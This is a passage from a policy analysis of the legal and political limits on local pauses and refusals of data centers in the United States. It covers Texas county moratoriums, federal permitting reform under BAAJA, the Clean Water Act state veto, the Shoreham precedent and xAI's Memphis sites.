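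Under the decision, pauses can still be challenged under the *Penn Central* factors, and the Court remarked that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism". But a developer has only a weak claim that a one-year halt on farmland is automatically a taking, since the owner can go on farming the land.

Under *Penn Central*, a developer's position is stronger the more money it has spent in reliance on existing rules. State law on vested rights works similarly, but some state courts require the owner to have begun physical work, even if it already owns the land and holds a permit. This rule is hard on data center developers, who spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before construction begins.

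By mid-September, a state judge had exempted ECO TIP West from a one-year data center pause that Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted in February, according to Beck's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (2026). The company said it had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the use was allowed by right, according to a law firm's client alert, WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). Beck describes the project as serving cryptocurrency miners, so the ruling did not exempt a frontier AI data center, but a frontier developer with a similar permit and similar spending could make the same argument.

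A developer also has to say clearly what property it lost. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a suit against a moratorium partly because the company was inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company may file again. This problem could be common, because many developers hold only a contract to buy the land if they get the approvals.

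The last ground is the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts read as limiting state and local rules that obstruct trade between states. Courts almost always strike down a rule that favors local businesses over outsiders, but they strike down a rule that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A county pause normally stops local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to win on the second test. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. WilmerHale and Legal 500 both list the commerce clause among possible claims, but no data center ruling so far is known to have relied on it.

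### Hill County tries a pause

Nobody had a full list of the data centers planned for Hill County, Texas, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. Developers had no duty to tell the county anything. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's governing body, knew of at least eight data centers, mostly from talk about farmers who had sold their land.

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners voted 3–2 for a one-year pause on new data centers outside the towns. It appears to have been the first such pause by any Texas county. Lakelander (2026) reported that Brassell broke the tie after the county attorney, David Holmes, warned that the measure exceeded the commissioners' authority and would probably lead to a lawsuit. Scotty Hawkins, who voted no, said he also wanted to stop the data centers but didn't think a moratorium was legal.

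Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the county was on good legal ground because the pause had an end date and officials had tied it to health and safety. He also told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Texas lacked "a good test case". Jim Holcomb, the commissioner who proposed the pause, hoped state leaders would see the vote as a plea for help.

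RCM Hill LLC sued in federal court 15 days later, asking for $100 million. The company said in *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) that it had spent over 16 months and nearly $1 million securing rights to more than 800 acres and preparing to build a 1,235 MW data center. By Epoch's ratios, that would leave roughly 880 to 1,030 MW for computing, close to the size of New Carlisle.

The suit combined most of the available arguments. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), RCM Hill claimed that Texas counties have no inherent police power and that no statute lets them pause development. It also claimed an automatic taking or, failing that, a taking under *Penn Central*, along with violations of due process and of the Texas constitution's protection of contracts. The claim about county power was much stronger than the automatic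 taking claim, which *Tahoe-Sierra* would have made hard to prove.

No judge decided either one. On June 4, the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the pause, 23 days after adopting it. County leaders said they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). RCM Hill later withdrew the suit, and the county paid $100,000 toward RCM Hill's legal fees.

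The county replaced the pause with a checklist for major industrial projects. Developers must report their expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents and local media, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. K&L Gates says the process can still affect a project's timing and cost, and that the county's authority to require it is uncertain.

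The firm also thinks the quick repeal appears to validate the suit's premise that Texas counties lack the power to halt projects. That inference is weak, because a small county facing a $100 million claim has good reason to settle even if it expects to win. Brassell told KXXV, a local television station, that the outcome felt like a loss in many ways but that the lawsuit had "flushed out multiple projects" the county hadn't known about.

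### Hood County backs down first

On February 10, commissioners in Hood County, also near Fort Worth, considered a six-month halt on new industrial development, but the proposal never led to a lawsuit. The halt could have affected four projects in early planning, including Comanche Circle, a proposed group of nine campuses with a combined capacity of up to 5 GW.

Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter from state Senator Paul Bettencourt to Attorney General Ken Paxton. Bettencourt, who chairs the Senate's local government committee, wrote that counties have only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly gives them. He asked Paxton to investigate any county that tried to adopt a moratorium. Commissioner Dave Eagle called it "just a threat letter to us", The Texas Tribune reported. The commissioners rejected the moratorium 3–2. Two weeks later, they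 rejected a second proposal and asked Paxton whether they had the power to adopt one. He had not answered as of August 11, according to KERA News' *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026).

Hood County may have had a better legal case than Hill County because its draft order (Hood County Commissioners Court, 2026) relied on a chapter of state law that lets certain counties regulate development in unincorporated areas, including the land that drains into Lake Granbury. Whether a power to regulate development includes a power to suspend it is open to argument, and Pennsylvania's highest court said no to a similar question in 2001. Although Hood County had a statute to cite, a letter was enough to stop it.

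Hood County has since slowed developers by other means. Some of them sued, arguing that two projects had been approved automatically because the county missed its deadlines. A judge dismissed the case in July (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* cautions that the ruling did not broadly expand county power.

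Hood County commissioners approved the concept plan for Comanche Circle in June, but in October they unanimously rejected the developer's appeal over on-site permits. They also voted 3–1 against a settlement that would have shrunk the project's footprint in the county from about 2,523 acres to 1,375. The commissioner who voted for it said it contained "concessions that we can't regulate", meaning terms the county had no power to demand. *Hood County rejects Comanche Circle data center settlement, permit appeal* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026) also reports the developer's warning that a rejection could lead to a lawsuit and a larger project with fewer restrictions.

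The county that never adopted a moratorium was still refusing permits to a 5 GW project in October, while the other county's moratorium delayed RCM Hill by at most 23 days. Ordinary permit decisions are less dramatic than a moratorium, but they are harder to challenge all at once.

### Few rulings so far

Despite hundreds of local bans and pauses, reports by early December covered only about five court rulings on whether a data center pause could stand. They came from California, North Carolina, Tennessee and Missouri, which had two. In October, a Missouri court issued an injunction against Benton County. In November, a judge refused to suspend Springfield's moratorium while a developer's suit continued, because the developer had not shown irreparable harm (roughly, harm that money awarded later couldn't repair). Companies linked to the same developer were involved in both cases, according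 to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026).

Developers won three of the five cases. Neither of their two defeats seems to have established that a pause was lawful, since the Tennessee case depended partly on how the company described its property and the Springfield one on interim harm. All five rulings came from trial courts and don't bind judges elsewhere. This win rate is also a poor estimate of how most pauses would fare in court, because developers are more likely to sue where the law favors them.

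There are few rulings partly because the pauses are short. A 90-day pause will often expire before a judge can hear the case, and a county that fears a large claim may repeal its pause first, as Hill County did. Even if a frontier developer wins, the delay can hurt it almost as much as losing would. ECO TIP West waited about seven months between the pause and the ruling, and the record for computing capacity at one site has recently doubled in about that time.

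### What legislatures take away and protect

State lawmakers can decide how much power local governments have without waiting for a court. West Virginia has taken away local power over qualifying projects. Texas restricts city moratoriums under House Bill 2559, which Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate. Industrial Info, a trade publication, reports a cap of 180 days in total.

In Lubbock, the procedure for adopting a pause takes about 90 days. The pause would last another 90 days, with one possible 90-day extension, according to Texas Public Radio's *'A long game'* (2026). A citizens' petition there asks for 18 months, three times the reported 180-day cap. Denton's council unanimously adopted a 90-day pause on December 1. Pauses this short will rarely delay a large campus that is waiting years for its grid connection.

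South Dakota, by contrast, moved to protect local refusals in 2026. A proposed one-year statewide moratorium failed, but the legislature passed Senate Bill 135, which, according to MultiState, prohibits the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban data centers. The law doesn't pause construction or require any town to refuse a data center. Developers there can't expect the state to overrule a county, but they can still bring claims under the federal Constitution. A later legislature can also ordinarily repeal the law.

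Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors construction, doubts that many states will follow West Virginia. He writes that advocates of new housing have had some success by moving decisions from towns, where neighbors object, to state governments, which care more about growth. He argues that this won't work for data centers because they have become so unpopular that states are restricting them too, and a governor gains little by forcing one on an angry town. He sees more support for them in the federal government.

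Texas is good evidence for his view. In November 2025, Governor Abbott sat beside Google's chief executive and called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the following June he was campaigning against data centers in residential neighborhoods, and by August he had paused their grid approvals. West Virginia passed its law in 2025, before most of the public had taken an interest.

But Britschgi's argument concerns new laws, and developers often don't need one. Hill County backed down under existing rules because its opponents could argue that the state had never given the county the power to refuse. In a state like that, developers have the advantage unless the legislature acts to help the towns. The Texas legislature meets on January 12, 2027, and Lubbock's mayor has said his city wants guidance from it.

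### Why the stated reason matters

Whether a government may stop a facility can depend on its reason for doing so. The Supreme Court's leading example is *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983). In 1976, California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent disposal method for their high-level waste. Federal law gave the federal government sole authority over the radiation safety of nuclear plants but left states their traditional authority over whether a power plant was needed and what it would cost.

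Two utilities argued that California was really regulating safety. The state replied that its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their waste might fill their storage and have to shut down, which would make nuclear power an unreliable and expensive investment. The Court accepted this explanation and let the halt on construction stand. The halt's legality depended on the purpose the state could credibly give for it, since the Court said that a halt grounded in safety concerns would have been invalid and declined to search for the lawmakers' true motive.

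Data center pauses already raise a version of this problem within states. The developer suing Eagan says the city overstepped by addressing electricity demand. Denton's pause cites grid reliability, which in Texas is mainly the responsibility of ERCOT and the state's utility commission. Denton also cites utility costs and environmental effects, so it would still have other reasons for the pause if grid reliability were rejected.

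The 1983 case is a problem for people who want refusals to slow dangerous AI. If Congress reserved the safety of AI models to the federal government, a county that banned data centers to prevent the release of untested models would be in roughly the position California avoided, and it would be legally much safer citing noise and groundwater. Even without such a law, a county would struggle to show that a dangerous model is a local matter, since the model endangers neighbors no more than people a thousand miles away. A careful county attorney will therefore advise officials to cite wells and traffic, which a developer can address with better cooling and a new road.

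## What the federal government can override, speed up or forbid

No federal statute governs where a company may build a data center, so county zoning and state permits apply in full until Congress passes a law that displaces them. By contrast, Congress divided authority over nuclear plants, keeping radiation safety for federal regulators and leaving the economics of power plants to the states. California's halt on nuclear plants survived in 1983 because of that division.

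The federal government could speed up its own agencies' approvals, override state and county refusals, or forbid construction. Since 2025 it has done a lot to speed up approvals and almost nothing to override refusals or forbid construction. Some older federal laws give states or counties a veto they would otherwise lack.

### The July 2025 permitting order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. A project qualifies for faster permitting if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Any new frontier AI facility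 easily meets the load threshold. Power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories that serve data centers can also qualify.

The order gives federal agencies a long list of tasks:

- The Commerce Department must start an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements.
- Agencies must look for ways to exempt projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, they must presume that the money alone doesn't trigger a review.
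- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must help speed up permits by changing its air, water and toxic-substance rules, and must identify polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse.
- The Army Corps of Engineers must consider a nationwide permit for work in waterways and wetlands.
- Wildlife agencies must review ten years of common construction activities together, so that each site needs less study of its own.

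These are all instructions to federal officials. The order doesn't require a state or county to approve anything, and a president couldn't create that duty by executive order without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that presidential orders need such authority, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

The order therefore does little for a campus on private farmland that needs no federal permit. In Sangamon County, Illinois, the county board could have refused CyrusOne's project no matter how quickly federal agencies worked. The order could affect such a site mainly through EPA's air rules, which state agencies apply when they permit generators. Looser federal rules could shorten a state's review, but states can generally keep stricter rules.

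### Federal land

The order also directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. The Energy Department announced four sites the next day, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. By November 2026, the administration was considering more than 35 data centers on public lands, according to *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

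County zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land. The law is less clear when a private company leases the land for its own business. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a company mining in a national forest refused to get a state permit. The Supreme Court assumed that federal law displaced state land use planning there, but held that California could still require a permit in order to enforce environmental standards.

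By that reasoning, a developer on leased federal land could probably ignore a county's zoning ban but might still need a state air permit for its turbines. New York's pause on state environmental permits could then apply to such a site even if a town's moratorium couldn't. The developer would also need water and either a grid connection or fuel, usually from companies that the state regulates.

Federal land has a disadvantage too, because a lease is a federal decision that can require NEPA review. NRDC reports that a judge stopped a data center on public land in Nevada after the administration tried to fast-track it. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up a large permitting bill in November while seeking amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands. The Senate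 passed the bill that week, and it makes rulings like the one in Nevada much less likely.

### The permitting law of December 2026

The Senate advanced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) in a procedural vote on November 9 and passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House approved it 249–176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

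BAAJA limits opponents' ability to stop a project by suing over its NEPA review. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) explains that only people who commented during the review and allege direct harm can sue, and they must do so within 150 days. If they win, the agency must correct the review, but the approval stays in force and construction can continue. The law firm notes limited exceptions for preliminary injunctions. NRDC objects that judges could no longer stop a project on public land even if the administration skipped the required review completely.

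Congress had been less willing to give this protection to data centers alone. In March, the House Judiciary Committee delayed a vote on the Protect American AI Act, which would have shielded data center permits from environmental lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center*, the environmental law group Earthjustice claimed a victory for the principle that data centers should get no special exemptions. Nine months later, Congress gave similar protection to nearly every kind of federally permitted project, including data centers.

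The law also makes it easier to build on wetlands. According to NRDC, a developer can now fill up to two acres without an individual permit, four times the previous limit, under a general permit. But these changes all concern federal approvals. A state court overturned Imperial County's approval, and nothing in the law firms' summaries suggests that BAAJA would have prevented that ruling.

BAAJA will probably affect frontier AI most through electricity supply. The law speeds up federal approval of transmission lines and gas pipelines, and it exempts many upgrades along existing routes from review. Faster pipeline approvals help developers who plan to burn gas on site, often to avoid waiting for a grid connection. New pipelines still take time to build, so the law may do little for campuses due to open in 2027.

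In return, data centers must pay more of the costs they cause. According to *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Sheppard, utilities can't shift those costs to other retail customers, and a data center must provide financial guarantees or contributions before a utility builds for it. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the Senate bill applied these protections to loads of 20 MW or more, including phased projects expected to grow that large. A developer couldn't avoid them by splitting a campus into small buildings under common control.

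Senator Martin Heinrich's office expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). That averages $5.5 billion a year across the industry, less than 1 percent of what the largest technology companies budgeted for capital spending in 2026. The cost may discourage some speculative developers, but it would be negligible for a frontier AI company.

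States gain more from another provision. Sheppard reports that they may treat data centers as a separate class of customer with a lower priority for connection than other large businesses. They may also require a data center to secure new generation, or to limit how much power it takes from the grid, before it gets service. A state that can't or won't ban data centers could still make them wait behind other large businesses for a connection. For a developer that needs the grid, that wait could last longer than most local pauses adopted so far.

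### What only Congress can override

BAAJA, the largest permitting overhaul in decades, still let county boards reject data centers through zoning, even though Republicans controlled both chambers when it passed and the president had spent months attacking communities that refused data centers. This is evidence against Christian Britschgi's hope that the federal government would be friendlier to data centers than the states, at least if being friendlier means overriding zoning votes.

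Congress could go further. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company with a federal certificate for an interstate pipeline can take private land by eminent domain, and local governments can't veto the route. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is less restrictive, letting local governments decide where cell towers go as long as they act within a reasonable time, support any refusal with substantial evidence and don't prohibit wireless service altogether. A similar law for data centers would probably void the moratoriums and 25 MW limits while leaving counties some say over noise and design.

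Congress can't order a county board to issue a permit. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government may not force state or local officers to carry out a federal program. So a federal override would have to remove the need for local approval or limit the grounds on which a county can refuse.

In May 2025, the House passed a moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of a larger budget bill. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the provision would have prevented local limits on AI data centers. That reading is open to dispute, because the provision dealt with the regulation of AI models and systems and may not have covered zoning rules for buildings. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1, so the courts never had to decide.

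Some House Republicans want to protect local refusals instead. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania that would restrict companies' ability to sue municipalities for rejecting data center applications. Developers would also have to commit to binding community benefit agreements or lose federal tax incentives. Such a law might have helped Saline Township, Michigan, which settled after developers sued it.

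The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, would bar the federal government from preempting state and local siting power on non-federal land. PRIA's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, a machine-written summary, adds that agencies couldn't require a government to give up that power in order to receive federal funds. This would close a route around *Printz*, because Congress can sometimes use grants to get cooperation that it can't order. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to make clear that a president can't use emergency powers to override local zoning.

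So far, supporters of construction have had to rely on persuasion. Saxena reported that the Commerce Department adviser who proposed guidance for states suggested that they ease reporting requirements for developers that invest in the communities where they build.

### The energy commission and large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while states regulate retail service. A data center of several hundred megawatts doesn't fit this division well because it is a retail customer that may connect directly to the high-voltage lines FERC regulates, and connecting it can require upgrades across several states.

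In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. State utility regulators objected that decisions about connecting customers belonged to them. In a narrower decision that December, FERC found that the grid operator PJM lacked clear rules for data centers built beside power plants. It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including some for customers that agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid.

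That order could help a campus next to an existing plant get power sooner, because the campus would need fewer grid upgrades before it opened. The order doesn't override local zoning, so a county can still block the campus by refusing to rezone the land, even if FERC and PJM are ready to connect it.

BAAJA expands FERC's duties but doesn't change this. The commission must rewrite its 1994 policy on transmission prices within 270 days, or by about the end of August 2027. It also gets a larger role in approving interstate power lines, although Sheppard notes that the law preserves some state powers over their location. The federal government is therefore more likely to override a state that blocks a power line than a county that blocks the data center the line would serve.

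### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

The administration's dispute with the states over AI is mostly about state regulation of AI developers, not state decisions on data centers. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, targets state requirements for developers, such as testing their models or disclosing risks.

The order had the attorney general create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Officials were to draft a national AI law for Congress, but they were not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

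The campaign has had some effect without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. Hill County, Texas, gave up its pause in much the same way.

The task force gives a county that bans data centers one more reason to cite traffic rather than concerns about untested models. The order may also make refusing data centers more attractive to people who want to control AI. If states lose their power to set rules for models, they will still have power over land, water and air permits, though it is poorly suited to controlling AI.

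### Bills that would forbid construction

Congress could stop data centers nationwide under its power over interstate commerce. Many local pauses failed because the bodies that imposed them lacked the power to do so. A national halt would avoid that objection, but developers could still claim compensation for money already spent.

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. According to WilmerHale, the bill would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", so the halt would have no fixed end date.

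This condition gives the bill much of its force. A company can wait out a one-year halt, but a halt that lasts until Congress passes an AI law gives the industry a strong reason to want that law, and its lobbyists would have to bargain over what goes into it. An open-ended condition can also turn a pause into something close to a ban. California's 1976 halt on nuclear plants was tied to the disposal of their most dangerous waste, and fifty years later the country still has no permanent site for it.

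Congress might also pass a weak AI law and declare the public safe, or repeal the moratorium without passing any safeguards. No Congress can prevent a later one from doing either. The bill would give supporters of AI regulation a stronger bargaining position for as long as they had the votes to keep the moratorium.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez don't have the votes to pass their bill. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so they would have to be introduced again.

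Two narrower Senate proposals would restrict data centers without halting all construction. According to congress.wiki's machine-written summary, the *GRID Act* would forbid new large data centers from connecting to the grid, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Data centers with their own power could still open, so the bill would do little to stop the frontier developers who already plan to generate power on site, and it could hurt their rivals more. *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a discussion draft from the office of Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, would have a federal commission certify data centers, check whether they still complied and fine those that didn't. Data centers need no such federal license now, so the draft would newly let a federal body refuse them.

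A future president who wanted to stop frontier AI construction without Congress would have few ways to do it. Many sites need no federal permit. Once a private project has all its federal approvals, BAAJA generally bars agencies from revoking them or interfering with the project, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*. An agency that does so in bad faith may owe the developer 25 to 50 percent of what the developer spent on development and construction, on top of other compensation.

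The protection has six exceptions. One covers urgent harm to life, health or national security, based on new information that the original review hadn't considered. A president might invoke it against a data center if evidence emerged that a model there was dangerous, but the agency would have to prove in court that the harm was immediate and specific. Another exception allows any action taken under an "applicable law or regulation", which is so broad that courts may take years to decide how much protection remains. The protection doesn't apply when a state or county revokes its own permit.

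### The state veto in the Clean Water Act

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act of 1972 is the best-known federal provision that gives states a veto. If a project needs a federal permit and may discharge into federally protected waters, the state where the discharge begins decides whether to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state can grant the certification, attach conditions, refuse, or waive its right to decide. If it refuses, the federal agency can't issue the permit.

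New York used this power to stop gas pipelines despite several federal approvals, as Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform* recounts. States could also delay projects by asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, which restarted the one-year deadline for a decision. Projects can also face delays after a state approves them. Washington State certified the Goldendale energy storage project in May 2023, but a state appeals court set the certification aside in September 2026 because it didn't explicitly require monitoring for leaks, according to National Law Review's *Washington Court Requires Explicit Leakage Monitoring in CWA § 401 Certification*.

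A data center needs this certification only if it also needs a federal permit, usually because it would fill wetlands or streams. A developer can often avoid filling them by moving a building. Pipeline developers have fewer options because a pipeline may have to cross dozens of streams to reach its customer. Section 401 is therefore more useful against a frontier campus's gas supply than against the campus itself. If a state refused to certify the only pipeline to a site with its own turbines, the finished buildings could be left without enough power, unless the developer could get a grid connection instead.

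The federal government weakened this veto twice in two days. On December 2, EPA (2026) announced a final rule on certification. The rule limits states to judging whether the discharge itself meets water quality requirements, and forbids them to ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). BAAJA, signed the next day, put similar limits into the statute, so a later administration can't remove them by rewriting a rule. The law cuts the maximum review to nine months for qualifying pipelines and interstate power lines.

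BAAJA also raises the standard of proof. A state now needs "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse or impose conditions, Foley & Lardner reports. The usual civil standard requires showing only that something is more likely than not. A state that refuses a pipeline because it opposes gas, or opposes the data center that will burn it, will struggle to meet the higher standard.

Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of a think tank that favors building clean energy quickly, defends the change, arguing that hostile states could otherwise use their certification power to block the transmission lines that wind and solar power need. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) objects that the law needlessly weakens a key protection for rivers and streams. Both may be right, since the same veto can stop a gas pipeline in New York and a power line in Arkansas.

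### Shoreham

The closest precedent for a local refusal that defeated a federally licensed facility is the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company began building it in the 1970s under a federal construction permit. Under federal law, the county and state could not use concerns about the reactor's safety as grounds for forbidding the plant to run.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each nuclear plant before the plant could run at full power. Such plans normally relied on local police, roads and shelters. Suffolk County studied evacuation and concluded that it couldn't move people out safely, because Long Island is narrow and residents east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to leave. In February 1983, the county legislature voted 15–1 not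 to adopt any plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the decision.

The county's refusal survived in court even though it was about radiation, a subject Congress had reserved to federal regulators. Federal law didn't require the county to write and carry out a plan for the plant, and declining to do so didn't amount to regulating the plant.

LILCO tried to have its own employees direct traffic and instruct the public in place of the county, but a state court ruled in 1985 that the company had no authority to use these police powers. The plant ran briefly for tests at up to 5 percent power. Federal regulators then changed their rules so they could assume local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. In 1988, President Reagan ordered federal officials to help with planning where local governments refused.

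These measures came too late to save the Shoreham nuclear plant. LILCO had spent more than $5 billion on the plant, which had earned nothing, and was running short of money. In February 1989, it agreed with Cuomo to close Shoreham and sell it to the state for one dollar in return for rate increases. Federal regulators still approved a full-power license that April. The plant never entered commercial service, and LILCO's customers paid for it for decades.

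The county won because a federal approval depended on something only local officials could provide, and because the delay ruined the owner. Supporters of refusals can cite this as evidence that a county can sometimes stop a facility it has no legal power to forbid. If Congress ever requires federal licenses for frontier data centers and a local emergency plan for each, counties could gain a similar veto over them.

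But three differences weaken the comparison with today's data centers. LILCO needed the state's permission to raise its rates, so Cuomo could offer it a deal that no governor could offer OpenAI or Google. LILCO also couldn't move its finished reactor, whereas a company with an idle data center can take out the chips, which are most of its cost, and install them elsewhere. And no federal approval for a data center currently depends on a county's cooperation the way Shoreham's license did.

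### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats will hold majorities in both the House and Senate from January 2027. Many wanted to wait until then to negotiate a better permitting law, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Now that BAAJA is law, to repeal any of it they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

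The party is also divided. Fifteen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for BAAJA, including its leader, Chuck Schumer. They don't necessarily oppose limits on data centers, and several presented the law as a way to make the industry pay. But a halt on construction would stop projects that many of them had just voted to speed up.

The new majority could do more with powers that don't require a separate law. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony about which companies get federal land and on what terms. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write BAAJA, has promised "rigorous oversight" of how the administration applies it. Congress could also use the annual spending bills to bar the Interior Department from spending money on leasing public land for data centers. Trump could veto such a bill, but he would risk shutting down part of the government over a policy that many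 voters dislike.

The leading House bill on state AI laws is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, which should include ordinary zoning. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan wants to revise the bill so states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones. If she succeeds, people who fear advanced AI would have a more direct way to seek controls in their own states than getting a building permit refused.

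The bills to protect local control may be the siting bills most likely to pass, because they have Republican sponsors and Democrats could support them without endorsing a national halt. They too must be reintroduced when the new Congress begins in January. Until one passes, a later Congress could still take away a county's power to refuse a data center, but the new one seems very unlikely to try.

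## Refused projects that moved or were redesigned within the United States

If counties keep the power to refuse data centers, the effect on AI depends on what developers do after a refusal. They can abandon the project, move it, redesign it for the same site, or win approval later by accepting conditions. Abandonment reduces computing capacity the most and is the hardest outcome to confirm, because a developer that gives up in one county may already be looking for land in another.

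Diode Ventures' project in Peculiar, Missouri, looked abandoned after the city removed data centers from its zoning code in October 2024. Five months later, Diode applied to rezone 515 acres in Charles City County, Virginia, for another campus. It withdrew that application after residents objected, though Janney (2025) reports that the company cited concerns about whether the site was ready. The Virginia campus may have been a replacement for the Missouri one, or Diode may have planned both from the start.

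The clearest example of a move is Tract's $14 billion project near Phoenix, which Tract soon proposed again nearby. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developers sued and kept their site.

Opposition can also push a developer back to an older plan. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, residents spent months fighting revised plans for a data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the developers then dropped the revisions and said they would build a 1.5-million-square-foot version that already had approval. Residents avoided a much bigger version, but they also lost a smaller one that the developers had proposed a month earlier.

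### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns, located its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the data center's power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This is the best-known story of a frontier developer escaping local opposition, but it is usually told as if xAI met resistance in Memphis and moved the whole project to Southaven.

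The dispute began with xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, which opened in a former factory in September 2024. According to ProPublica, elected officials had no vote on the project because xAI neither sought nor received tax incentives, and some learned about it from the news. To avoid waiting years for enough grid power, xAI brought in gas turbines, as many as 35 at the peak. Opponents said the turbines needed air permits. Fortune (2025) noted that Memphis already had an "F" grade for ozone from the American Lung Association. Residents' only chance to hear from the company in person was the county health department's hearing on the turbines in April 2025.

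The county did not refuse xAI a permit. In July 2025, it granted one for 15 turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt*, and xAI removed the other 20.

By then xAI had bought a warehouse in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis for Colossus 2. Hoodline (2025) reported that documents suggested xAI might put 40 to 90 turbines there, but that the Greater Memphis Chamber said the company had no such plans. That summer, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, installed turbines on the land and ran power lines back to the warehouse. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* calls this "something of an end around" the opposition in Memphis.

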